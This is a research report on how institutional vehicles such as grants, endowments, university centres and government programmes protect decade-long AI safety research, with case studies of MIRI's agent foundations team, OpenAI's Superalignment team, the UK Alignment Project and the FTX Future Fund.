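# How to house AI safety research that takes ten years: grants, endowments, universities, focused research organizations and government programmes

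## What makes a safety research programme take ten years, and what cuts it short?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the pursuit of aims their designers never intended. Work on the last of these problems is called alignment. In much safety research, a team can test an existing model for some fault and publish within a year. Other questions need a decade-scale programme, a line of research whose main result comes only after about ten years of connected work. Grants, contracts and research posts mostly last one to five years, so such a programme has to be renewed several times, and the early renewals come due before it has much to show.

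Whether a research programme survives depends partly on its vehicle, the legal and financial arrangement that employs the researchers and holds the money. Vehicles differ in how well they prevent reallocation, which means moving a programme's money, people or attention to other work before the programme has finished. This protection is called insulation, and it can be judged by who can stop or redirect the work and how much notice they must give. For example, a ten-year grant provides only a month of insulation if the funder can cancel it with a month's notice.

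### Two kinds of slow work

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what goals, reasoning and agency are, which its practitioners hope will help align advanced AI. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that most engineers can reason precisely about situations nobody has yet observed and choose a design accordingly, but AI developers cannot. The theory he and his colleagues want would let researchers ask exact questions about how a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) would behave after it had learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents.

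The difficulty begins with the textbook account of a rational agent, which chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ is how good the outcome is. This suits an agent that stands outside its problem, as a chess player stands outside the board. A real AI system is part of the world it has to predict. It is too small to contain a full model of a world that includes itself, and it may rewrite the very code that does the maximising. It is also unsure of things that follow logically from what it already knows, such as the result of a long calculation, and ordinary probability theory is no help there, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Logical induction, an earlier result in the tradition that Gillen's team continues,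 is a way to hold reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. That deals with one difficulty out of several. The team's current projects include a theory of what concepts are and better foundations for game theory, which gives some idea of how far the field stands from a tool that an AI company could run on a model.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software, hardware or a control system meets a stated specification. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to try. Suppose a controller $\pi$ flies a drone whose state $x$ (such as its position and speed) changes according to $\dot{x} = f(x, \pi(x))$. The drone starts somewhere in a set $X_0$ and must never enter an unsafe set $X_u$. Nobody can simulate every starting point, but we can prove the drone stays safe by finding a smooth function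 $B$ that is zero or less everywhere in $X_0$, greater than zero everywhere in $X_u$, and never increases as the drone moves, so that $\nabla B(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \le 0$ for every state. Since $B$ starts at or below zero and never increases, the drone can never reach $X_u$.

The proof takes three lines, but the work around it takes years. Researchers have to write down $f$, a model of the drone in real wind, and define $X_u$. Defining $X_u$ is fairly easy for a drone near a building, but for a general-purpose AI system it would be something like "serious harm", which no one has defined mathematically. The controller may also be a neural network. In a common design, each unit of the network is either on or off for a given input, so a network of 300 units has up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, on-off patterns to check. Researchers therefore need methods that handle most patterns at once,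 and then software that implements those methods. Once the software exists, engineers can apply it to a power grid or a medical device, where they may well discover that the specification was wrong.

Verification and agent foundations both move from concepts to tools to applications, but they are slow at different stages. In verification, the mathematics of small cases is settled, and a programme can deliver a working checker or a verified component along the way for a funder to inspect. Agent foundations is harder to protect because its greatest uncertainty comes at the start, and for years outsiders may be unable to tell its progress from failure.

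Skill builds slowly in both. A newcomer needs years of mathematics and then has to learn which promising ideas have already failed. Nobody has written down many of those failures. When a team breaks up, its members take that knowledge with them, and a new team with the same budget has to relearn some of it.

### How programmes end early

A programme can stop for scientific reasons, because its problem turns out to be solved or insoluble. The endings that matter when choosing how to house a programme mostly have other causes.

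- The funder changes its priorities, and declines to renew or renews only for work closer to its new interests.
- The host withdraws. A host is the larger body, such as a university faculty, that employs a group's staff and administers its money, and it can close a group that still has willing donors. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, is the best-known loss of a host in this field.
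- The leader leaves, and nobody else can argue for the budget or explain why the parts belong together.
- Fixed-term staff go. A researcher with a year left on a contract has good reason to spend part of it looking for the next one.
- Better-paid employers hire the team. Here the money may be perfectly safe and the programme ends anyway.
- Events make the plan obsolete, because a rival method has overtaken it or because the technology is moving faster than the plan assumed.

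These causes seldom occur alone, as the history of agent foundations illustrates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was long the field's main home, made agent foundations its primary focus from 2013. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research, and later to policy and communications. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. As AI advanced, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had grown pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The institute's leaders considered giving the team a new direction, or keeping it as an independent group under fiscal sponsorship, where MIRI would have administered money that donors gave for that group alone. They decided to part ways instead.

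The researchers still believed in the work, but they had lost their shared employer. A commenter under MIRI's newsletter wrote afterwards that the field still had no new institutional home. A network called AFFINE had applied for money on behalf of several former members but had received relatively little, so people were still applying individually. Scott Garrabrant, one of the team that left, has since joined Gillen's group at Resolution, another research organisation. Gillen does not dispute the premise behind MIRI's decision. He thinks this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that slowing the race towards it generally matters more, but he plans to continue. He and MIRI differ more over how to respond to timelines (estimates of when AI systems able to do most human intellectual work will exist) than over the merit of the research.

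### OpenAI's Superalignment team

AI companies have more money and computing power than any nonprofit in the field, and in July 2023 one of them, OpenAI, made what looked like a long commitment. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems in four years, a deadline Leike put at mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at scale. This reversed the order of work in agent foundations, because OpenAI held that researchers could already study many of these problems by experimenting on existing models. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over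 four years.

In May 2024, a little over ten months later, OpenAI dissolved the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the fullest account of what happened in between, based on conversations with about six people familiar with the team. They all said the team never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power. It drew instead on the company's ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between the quarterly meetings. The lack of computing power blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

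According to one of these people, nobody told the team how the 20% would be calculated. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1 to 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The first reading would have given the team four times as much computing power as the second. Under the third, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026, and no one could have shown before then that it had broken its promise. The promise also covered only the computing power secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would fall as the company bought more chips.

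Losing a leader also hurt the team. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and never came back to work after Altman returned soon afterwards. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Most of them said that the shortages then grew worse, while one said that they had existed from the beginning. All spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so an outsider cannot judge how much each was in a position to see. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

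OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it described the change to other reporters as a reorganisation. It said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, and in Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that this had begun "weeks ago". If so, the reorganisation was under way before the two leaders' departures became public. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and set out an approach that Kahn reads as a turn towards testing models under development and away from theory about how to make later ones safe. That is a defensible view of safety research, but adopting it meant changing priorities less than a year into a four-year plan.

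The roughly 25 people still on the team kept their jobs and moved to other groups at OpenAI, but their work together ended. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left the company after Sutskever and Leike.

OpenAI has since reorganised other teams in much the same way. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group of seven, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, whose members OpenAI moved to other teams. An August 2026 report that it had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, is disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson denied this and said that the leaders for each area of risk all report to the head of safety. Both sides accept that different people in existing teams are now responsible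 for those areas. This may work well for assessing risks, which can be divided by subject, but a long research programme is harder to divide and can end even if the company still employs all its members.

### Five vehicles and what to ask of them

Five other arrangements offer more protection than a team inside a company, at least on paper. A multi-year grant is a funder's commitment to pay for a fixed period, after which the recipient has to ask again. An endowment is invested capital whose owner spends only a share each year, so that the income continues indefinitely. A university centre relies on the permanence of its host, and its senior members may have tenure, which means their posts have no end date and the university can dismiss them only for narrow causes. A focused research organization is a time-limited nonprofit with a full-time team that builds one tool, dataset or method for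 a field. A government agency such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) can hire a programme director, an expert on a fixed term who designs, funds and redirects one programme. One such programme is ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which set out to bring mathematical guarantees to AI systems and changed course partway.

Each vehicle can be judged by how long the money is really committed, who can stop or redirect the work and with how much warning, whether the staff stay, and how much money, speed and freedom to change course must be given up to protect the work. OpenAI publicly committed to Superalignment for four years, but its working commitment ran for a quarter. The company's executives could end the programme, and the remaining staff heard of the decision after Leike had resigned. OpenAI gave up almost nothing, since it kept the right to move chips and people whenever its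 view changed. Any vehicle that protects research better has to take that freedom away from somebody.

Protection from outside pressure stops a funder, a host or a rival employer from ending work that the researchers still think worth doing. Protection that also holds the researchers to a plan they no longer believe in is usually a defect in a young field. The Superalignment team expected its priorities to "evolve substantially". A good arrangement would have left it free to change them while protecting its supply of chips from quarterly budget decisions.

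It is harder to say whether a programme was cut short when the doubts come from the people in charge. Soares and Yudkowsky knew agent foundations well and shared its purpose, and in their view MIRI had changed its mind because of the evidence. For the researchers, an employer had withdrawn. It is probably more useful to treat a programme as cut short unless the people doing the work decided to end or redirect it, because the vehicle exists to protect their years of connected effort. By that rule, unrestricted funding, which a recipient may spend on any work within its mission, can protect an organisation thoroughly while hardly protecting a programme inside it. Restricted money of the kind that MIRI considered for its team would have tied the funds to the research, but the team would then have depended on donors willing to restrict their gifts to that purpose.

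## Does longer and more patient funding change what researchers produce?

Ten-year funding is worthwhile only if researchers use the time differently from those who must reapply every three years. The best evidence on this comes from economic theory, a laboratory experiment, American biomedical research and a survey of professors, and none of it comes from AI safety. Much of it relies on counts of papers and citations, which are at best a rough guide to whether a long programme will produce the one result its researchers want.

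### Why early failure should be cheap

The economist Gustavo Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, modelled a worker who has two periods in which to succeed or fail. In each period the worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known probability of success $p_1$, or try a new method whose probability of success $p_2$ nobody knows. The new method looks worse at the start, but a single success would make it look better than the old one:

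$$E[p_2] < p_1 < E[p_2 \mid \text{success}].$$

A researcher who explores tries a new method first, keeps it if it succeeds and returns to the conventional method if it fails. Suppose the conventional method works half the time, while the new one is equally likely to be useless or to work 80% of the time. The new method then has a 40% chance of succeeding at the first attempt, and a success would show that it is the kind that works 80% of the time. Over two periods, exploring yields $0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.02$ expected successes, compared with 1 from always using the conventional method, so it is barely worthwhile. Over ten periods, exploring yields 5.98 compared with 5, because the researcher has more time to use a good method after finding it.

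The funder or employer sees only the results, though, and has to infer from them what the worker did. In this example the four possible sequences have these chances:

| Results in the two periods | If the worker plays safe | If the worker explores |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 32% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 8% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure, then failure | 25% | 30% |

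The cheapest contract that gets a worker to explore a new method pays nothing for an early success by itself, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. A worker who succeeds and then fails earns nothing, since that pattern strongly suggests they used the conventional method. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns something, as does one who succeeds twice. If the new method is unlikely enough to succeed, the contract may even pay for failure in the first period, because that failure is then the best available sign that the worker tried it.

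All this requires a funder who can commit to both periods. Under a series of short contracts, the first payment can depend only on the first result. Rewarding success then encourages people to use the conventional method, while they can earn a reward for failure by idling. Manso proves that if the new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get anyone to try it. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages idling, but it also gives a hard-working person a reason to choose the conventional method. When that is the greater danger, the funder does best to promise in advance to keep people on for longer than it will later want to.

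Manso finds that timely feedback is essential to exploration, because people who never hear how they are doing cannot tell when to drop a bad idea. But frequent review leads people to repeat what already works when they could also lose their pay or their job at each review. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which received its computing power in quarterly allocations, faced this harmful kind of review.

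The model also depends on everyone being able to recognise a success when the first period ends. That is doubtful in agent foundations, so a funder who tolerates early failure may be unable to tell whether a researcher tried something bold or did little work.

### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to target chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would probably lose his funding without strong results in time. He got them within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize.

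Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* because they suspect that most scientists would have taken the advice. To test whether gentler funding terms lead scientists to take more risks of this kind, they compared NIH grantees with investigators chosen by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit.

The standard NIH grant, called an R01, typically lasted three to five years. It paid for a defined project, provided little useful feedback between reviews, and ended if the reviewers declined to renew it. HHMI usually appointed investigators for five years at a time and let them change direction whenever they liked. Eminent scientists reviewed their work in some depth but looked at only five papers from the whole term. Investigators who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for another source.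 The first review was also lenient, with about 15% of investigators losing their posts, against 28% at the second. A scientist's publications helped to predict the outcome only at the second review. HHMI's terms are close to the optimal ones in Manso's model.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI investigators were already outstanding when they were appointed, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would not have isolated the effect of the funding. The prizes were small, and the winners still needed NIH money. The researchers estimated each person's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and similar facts, and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. They dropped 49 people who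 had no reasonable match. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, which removes any lasting difference in talent.

By this method, appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% of their field by 55%, and the number in the top 1% by 97%. The 97% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 23% more such papers to roughly three times as many. A simpler before-and-after comparison of the two groups gives 44% for the same measure. The two groups performed alike for about three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. Someone evaluating the scheme on an NIH timetable might therefore have concluded that it had no effect.

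The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, after adjusting for year of publication. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence of greater risk-taking, but total output rose by about as much, so any single paper may have been no more likely to be cited so little. The change in the investigators' subject matter is stronger evidence. After appointment, the keywords on their papers overlapped with those on their earlier work about 10% less than the prize winners' did.

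The weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. HHMI's panel was looking for people about to do something remarkable. If it could recognise them before their publications showed it, those scientists might have branched out on any funding. Azoulay and colleagues cannot rule this out, though universities nominated the candidates and had few places to fill, so adventurous scientists could not simply apply in large numbers.

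Even a perfect comparison between HHMI investigators and NIH grantees could not separate the effects of HHMI's terms, because HHMI offered longer appointments, a forgiving first review, freedom to change projects, better feedback and much more money together. Its investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees did. The study is good evidence that the whole package helps exceptional mid-career scientists, but it does not show whether the five-year term would help on its own.

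### What professors would do with more years

Long grants are hard to study at American universities because there are so few of them. The median grant at the largest universities lasts three years, and grants of more than six years are exceptionally rare. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) therefore asked professors to imagine a long grant. They emailed about 132,000 people at some 150 institutions and received 4,175 usable replies, a response rate of a little over 3%. Respondents and non-respondents had similar grants and publications.

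Myers and Tham asked each professor to consider a grant with a size picked at random between $100,000 and $2 million and a length between two and ten years. The professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger versions of current projects, and more accurate results. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed. They had no clear average effect on the choice of riskier projects, but tenured and untenured professors responded differently. Myers and Tham estimate that extending a grant from three years to ten would raise the share choosing riskier projects by about 12 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Their explanation is that untenured professors may face a decision about their jobs on a timetable that a longer grant doesn't change.

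Myers and Tham describe the effects of grant design as small, since changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30% shifts the choice of any strategy by only a point or two. That description is fair for the changes funders usually consider, but a ten-year grant would be more than three times the usual length, and their figures do not rule out a noticeable effect on tenured staff.

In a second exercise, the professors compared a shorter grant with a longer one and said how much money the longer grant would have to provide for the two to be equally attractive. On average, they would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for each additional year. Excluding the tenth of respondents most willing to make this trade lowers the figure to about $34,000. Since 2015, the NIH has offered a similar trade in practice, through an award that lasts about 30% longer than its usual grants and pays 10 to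 20% less. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others expected to lay people off.

The professors' answers had no consequences for them, and the question covered only the value of having more time to spend a fixed sum received at once. It did not cover the value of a commitment to continued funding, which a team needs if it must pay salaries for ten years.

Grants seem to influence what people study more than how boldly they study it. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, found that scientists' work moved towards the subject of their grants, most of all among those funded by ARPA-E, an American energy agency that recruits newcomers. This is mixed news for a safety programme, because a funder that can draw mathematicians into a field can presumably draw them out again by changing its priorities.

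### Length, tolerance and job security

Of the three, length alone has the weakest support. Only Myers and Tham varied it separately, and they found that longer funding encouraged risk-taking among people who were already secure. The HHMI results do suggest a minimum length, because a funder who judges new work before its fourth or fifth year may be judging too soon. A grant can also feel shorter than it is when researchers must prepare for the next one. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni, writing for Brookings (2023), note that researchers use the NIH's small R21 awards to prepare for an R01 application, so they have good reason to publish something quickly.

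The case for tolerating failure is stronger, partly because a laboratory experiment separates its effect from those of money and prestige. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso gave volunteers a business task in which they could repeat a known strategy or look for a better one. Those who were not penalized for early failure and were rewarded for later success explored more, and were more likely to find a new strategy, than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. A laboratory session is very different from a decade of mathematics, but the fixed-wage result suggests that removing the penalty for failure is not enough, and that people also need to gain something from eventual success.

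*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined the renewal of more than 100,000 R01 grants between 1980 and 2015 and found that the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates. This held for all four measures of risk, which were whether the work had extreme results, whether it disrupted its field, how far it departed from the scientist's earlier research, and how much it differed from what others were doing. It also held after adjusting for differences between scientists, institutions and grants, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. This is a working paper, and the pattern might partly reflect weaknesses that reviewers could see but the data did not capture. Randomised trials of the NIH's review process, which Azoulay proposed in a 2023 Brookings essay, would be the way to find out. If the pattern is real, a programme that has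 to win three renewals in ten years faces the penalty three times, and any tolerance for risk written into the first grant does not bind the panel that decides on the second.

The evidence on job security is mixed. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* reports that in the laboratory, the threat of dismissal could discourage exploration, and a guaranteed payment on leaving reduced this effect. HHMI's two-year wind-down served much the same purpose. Myers and Tham's findings on tenured professors are also consistent with this, although tenure tends to come with a reputation and resources that also make it easier to take risks. A study of European Research Council grants suggests the opposite. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and colleagues found early-career scientists who won a grant were more likely to take up risky research than unsuccessful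 applicants, with no such effect among advanced researchers. Both findings can be true, because the European study compared having a grant with not having one, while Myers and Tham compared long grants with short ones. A young researcher may need the money first, and a longer grant may make a difference only once their job is safe.

Most of this evidence concerns scientists who lead laboratories. In a ten-year programme, junior staff do much of the work, and they may be on two-year contracts even when the grant lasts the full ten years. They would still have good reason to choose problems they can finish before their next job application.

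## How far does a multi-year grant protect a programme?

A grant agreement normally sets out a period, a maximum sum and a description of the work. How firmly it commits the funder to pay for the whole period depends on its terms for when the money arrives, what the team may spend it on, and how the funder can withdraw.

### From award to renewal

Some funders pay the whole grant at the start. Others pay in instalments, which may depend on the team meeting a milestone, or in arrears, after the team has done the work and paid its own bills. A team that already has the money can keep working for a while during a disagreement with its funder, but a team waiting to be reimbursed has to use its host's cash or stop.

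The money may also be restricted to one project. The organisation then can't spend it on other teams, but the project's team needs the funder's permission to follow a better idea. Many agreements also contain a break clause, which allows the grant to be ended early after a fixed period of notice, even if nobody has broken the terms.

The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research launched in July 2025, is a public example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs it from inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has published the standard agreement for the grants it pays directly. DSIT normally pays nothing until the Treasury has approved the grant. After that, the team reports every month and claims for work it has finished and paid for, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. A team can wait more than two months to be reimbursed for money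 it spends on the first day of a month.

DSIT also reviews the grant every month. After a review it may let the work continue, demand changes, set new performance targets, raise or cut the grant for the next financial year, or end it. Only DSIT can alter the project's scope, on "reasonable written notice". If another funder offers to share the cost, the team has to tell DSIT, which can forbid the team to accept. Ending the grant under the break clause requires 30 working days' notice, or about six weeks, because the covering letter shortens the three months in DSIT's general terms.

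So a team on this contract has about six weeks of protection, whatever the stated funding period. It cannot secure more, because the DSIT agreement is not negotiable, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Other funders in the scheme may offer different terms. A government department has good reasons to keep such powers over public money, and it may seldom use them. But someone deciding whether to move countries for a research post has to consider what the funder could do as well as what it will probably do.

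The grant also depends on the host university, because DSIT signs the agreement with it. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the grant ends, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

The team has to apply again before the grant runs out, often against new competitors and under whatever priorities the funder has by then. A panel considering the renewal of a three-year grant may therefore have only two years of work to judge, but the Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers.

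### The arithmetic of renewal

If a programme needs $T$ years and each grant lasts $L$ years, the team must win $\lceil T/L \rceil - 1$ renewals, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If the funder renews with probability $p$ each time, the chance of lasting the full period is

$$p^{\lceil T/L \rceil - 1}.$$

For a ten-year programme and an 80% chance at each renewal, this gives:

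| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Chance of lasting ten years | Renewal rate needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19 | 1% | 98.8% |
| 1 year | 9 | 13% | 97.6% |
| 2 years | 4 | 41% | 94.6% |
| 3 years | 3 | 51% | 92.8% |
| 4 years | 2 | 64% | 89.4% |
| 5 years | 1 | 80% | 80% |

The 80% renewal rate is only an illustration, though it is close to the 85% of Howard Hughes investigators who kept their posts at the first review. Many programmes would have a lower rate. If reviewers penalise risky work, as they seem to at the US National Institutes of Health, a bold programme might have a 70% chance at each renewal, and so a 34% chance of getting through three renewals to reach its tenth year.

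Using the same renewal rate for grants of every length overstates how well programmes survive on long grants, because a funder will probably look harder at a request for five more years than at a request for one. The formula also slightly understates survival on short grants, because it treats all programmes as equally likely to be renewed. Suppose half of them have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half 65%. The average is still 80%, but 57% of programmes survive three renewals instead of 51%. Only the programmes that reviewers already like benefit, with 86% of them surviving. Of the others, which would probably include agent foundations, 27% survive.

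A ten-year programme on three-year grants with an 80% renewal rate is funded for an average of 7.8 years. That loss would be tolerable for much research, since a project that stops in year six has published six years of papers. But a programme whose main result comes at the end may lose most of its value if it stops early.

### What AI safety funders offer

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's main philanthropic funders. Its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research set aside about $40 million to spend over five months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and funding for a single project would usually last six months to two years. The call also offered start-up money for new academic laboratories and unrestricted general support for research nonprofits.

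Open Philanthropy did not promise renewals in the call, so it could withdraw from a line of research by not making another grant. It was also selective about slow, abstract work. Projects had to study large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or produce insights that might plausibly transfer to them. Open Philanthropy welcomed some theory, including work on why models generalise well or badly, but set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

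The Alignment Project began with £15 million. By February 2026 it had new backers and £27 million for about 60 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. That is an average of about £450,000 per project. UK AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if AISI was paying directly. A grant could support a PhD student who worked on the project, but AISI did not intend it to cover a full four-year doctorate. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund normally pays the whole sum at the end, after AISI has approved a final report, according to UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*.

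A ten-year programme funded by the longest of these grants would need four renewals, and there might be no competition to enter. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect applications to reopen in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A team whose 12-month project started in December 2025 might do excellent work and still have no second round to apply to. The renewal rate in the formula therefore has to account for the chance that the scheme ends, as well as the chance that reviewers reject the team's application.

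Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has made the longest commitment among these newer offers. In October 2026 it pledged computing worth $50 million a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that act with some independence. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* lists beneficiaries including an Oxford-led laboratory called BOLD, a project called SOFAIR led by University College London, and Imperial College London. They will use the computing through British cloud companies.

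A laboratory could plan a series of large experiments around five years of computing, but it can't pay salaries with computing, and a mathematician working on agent foundations may need very little of it. The pledge is reportedly in dollars, not in chips or hours, so the amount of computing will depend on how Nvidia and its partners price it. The reported terms also include no remedy if Nvidia delivers less in the fourth year than in the first. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team had a similar weakness, although outside universities can at least complain publicly if the computing doesn't arrive.

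### When a second funder helps

Suppose two funders could each pay for a whole programme, and each has an 80% chance of renewing its grant. With only one of them, the programme has a 51% chance of surviving three renewals. With both deciding independently, they both refuse only 4% of the time, and the chance rises to 88%. If the second funder always copies the first, the chance remains 51%. If it copies half the time and decides independently otherwise, both refuse 12% of the time, and the chance is 68%.

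These figures assume that either funder could carry the full cost alone. If each pays half and the programme can't run on half, both have to renew every time. If they decide independently, the chance of surviving three renewals falls to $(0.8 \times 0.8)^3$, or 26%, about half the chance with a single funder. Splitting the cost is safer when the programme can shrink for a while without breaking up, for example by postponing new hires.

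The number of funders behind the Alignment Project is a poor guide to how many independent decisions a team can expect. The coalition has sixteen named members, including governments, charities, investors and AI companies. Each may score applications by its own criteria, so a proposal that one funder dislikes could still appeal to another. But OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, created no new selection process and would go to projects that had already passed the existing one. OpenAI had a sensible motive, since it could hardly call the research independent if it chose the projects itself. Its money therefore funded more of the projects that had passed, but gave rejected teams no second review.

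Funders can also cut back at the same time because their money comes from the same source. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business all support the Alignment Project, and a slump in the AI industry would hurt them and Nvidia together.

There are few funders outside these groups. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy listed six other funding schemes for applicants. AISI ran three of them, and Schmidt Sciences, which later joined AISI's coalition, ran a fourth. The list was only a selection, but it left few options for a researcher who disagreed with the views of two or three organisations.

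### Ten years for a centre at Cambridge

Some grants are long enough that a programme doesn't need to seek renewal. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million for a new centre to study the opportunities and dangers of AI. Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes the centre as a partnership between Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened at Cambridge in October 2016. The Trust's grant, spread over ten years, was its core funding, according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*.

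Price, the philosopher who led the centre, described its mission as building a new community of researchers from many disciplines, with links to technologists and policymakers. Three years would have been a short time for that, because a new centre has to recruit people, persuade several universities to cooperate, and let philosophers and computer scientists learn enough of each other's subjects to be useful. With ten years of core funding, the centre could do all this before its survival depended on the results.

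The grant averaged £1 million a year. Price counted ten projects, so an even split would have given each about £100,000 a year, which might pay for one researcher and some expenses. If the yearly sum stayed the same, annual inflation of 3% would have reduced its buying power by nearly a quarter by the tenth year. The grant therefore protected the centre better than it protected any single project, and a large project would have had to find other funders with their own timetables.

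The long grant also did not keep every partner open. The Future of Humanity Institute, part of the Oxford side of the collaboration, closed about two years before the grant was due to end.

The grant's ten years, counted from the centre's opening, end in October 2026. That date would have affected decisions long before it arrived, because a fixed grant has less time left to run each year. A researcher who joined at the start had ten years of core funding ahead, but one who joined in 2024 had only two. From late 2022, the grant could no longer cover all of a new four-year doctorate. Nor could it ever have funded a full ten years of a programme conceived in the centre's fourth year. CSaP's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a later Cambridge listing, includes an early-career fellow among the centre's members, a kind of post that usually has its own end date.

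### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

All these calculations assume that the funder will still have the money. In February 2022 the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund, whose interests included AI safety. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*).

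FTX failed in November 2022. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit over possible* (2022) reported that the fund's staff had resigned together and had written that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's red flags were seen in all corners of his empire* cited one person familiar with the matter who put the unpaid commitments at about $90 million. A doctoral student in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge had to drop out because his money never came.

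Researchers who had already received their money could also lose it. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company to recover, or "claw back", some payments it made in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, so that creditors paid just before the filing do not do better than the rest. A second type of claim is harder to prove but can cover payments made up to two years before the filing. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so every grant it had paid fell within those two years.

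In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments from it to return them by the end of the month, though The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* notes that it did not mention the Future Fund or its grantees directly. Howcroft found researchers trying to give money back before anyone could order them to. The uncertainty lasted until November 2024, when the deadline for new claims passed. The FTX estate seems not to have sought an extension, and *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* concludes that most grantees were then safe, except those who already faced a court claim or had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. For two years, a cautious team would have had to keep money in reserve in case it had to repay its grant.

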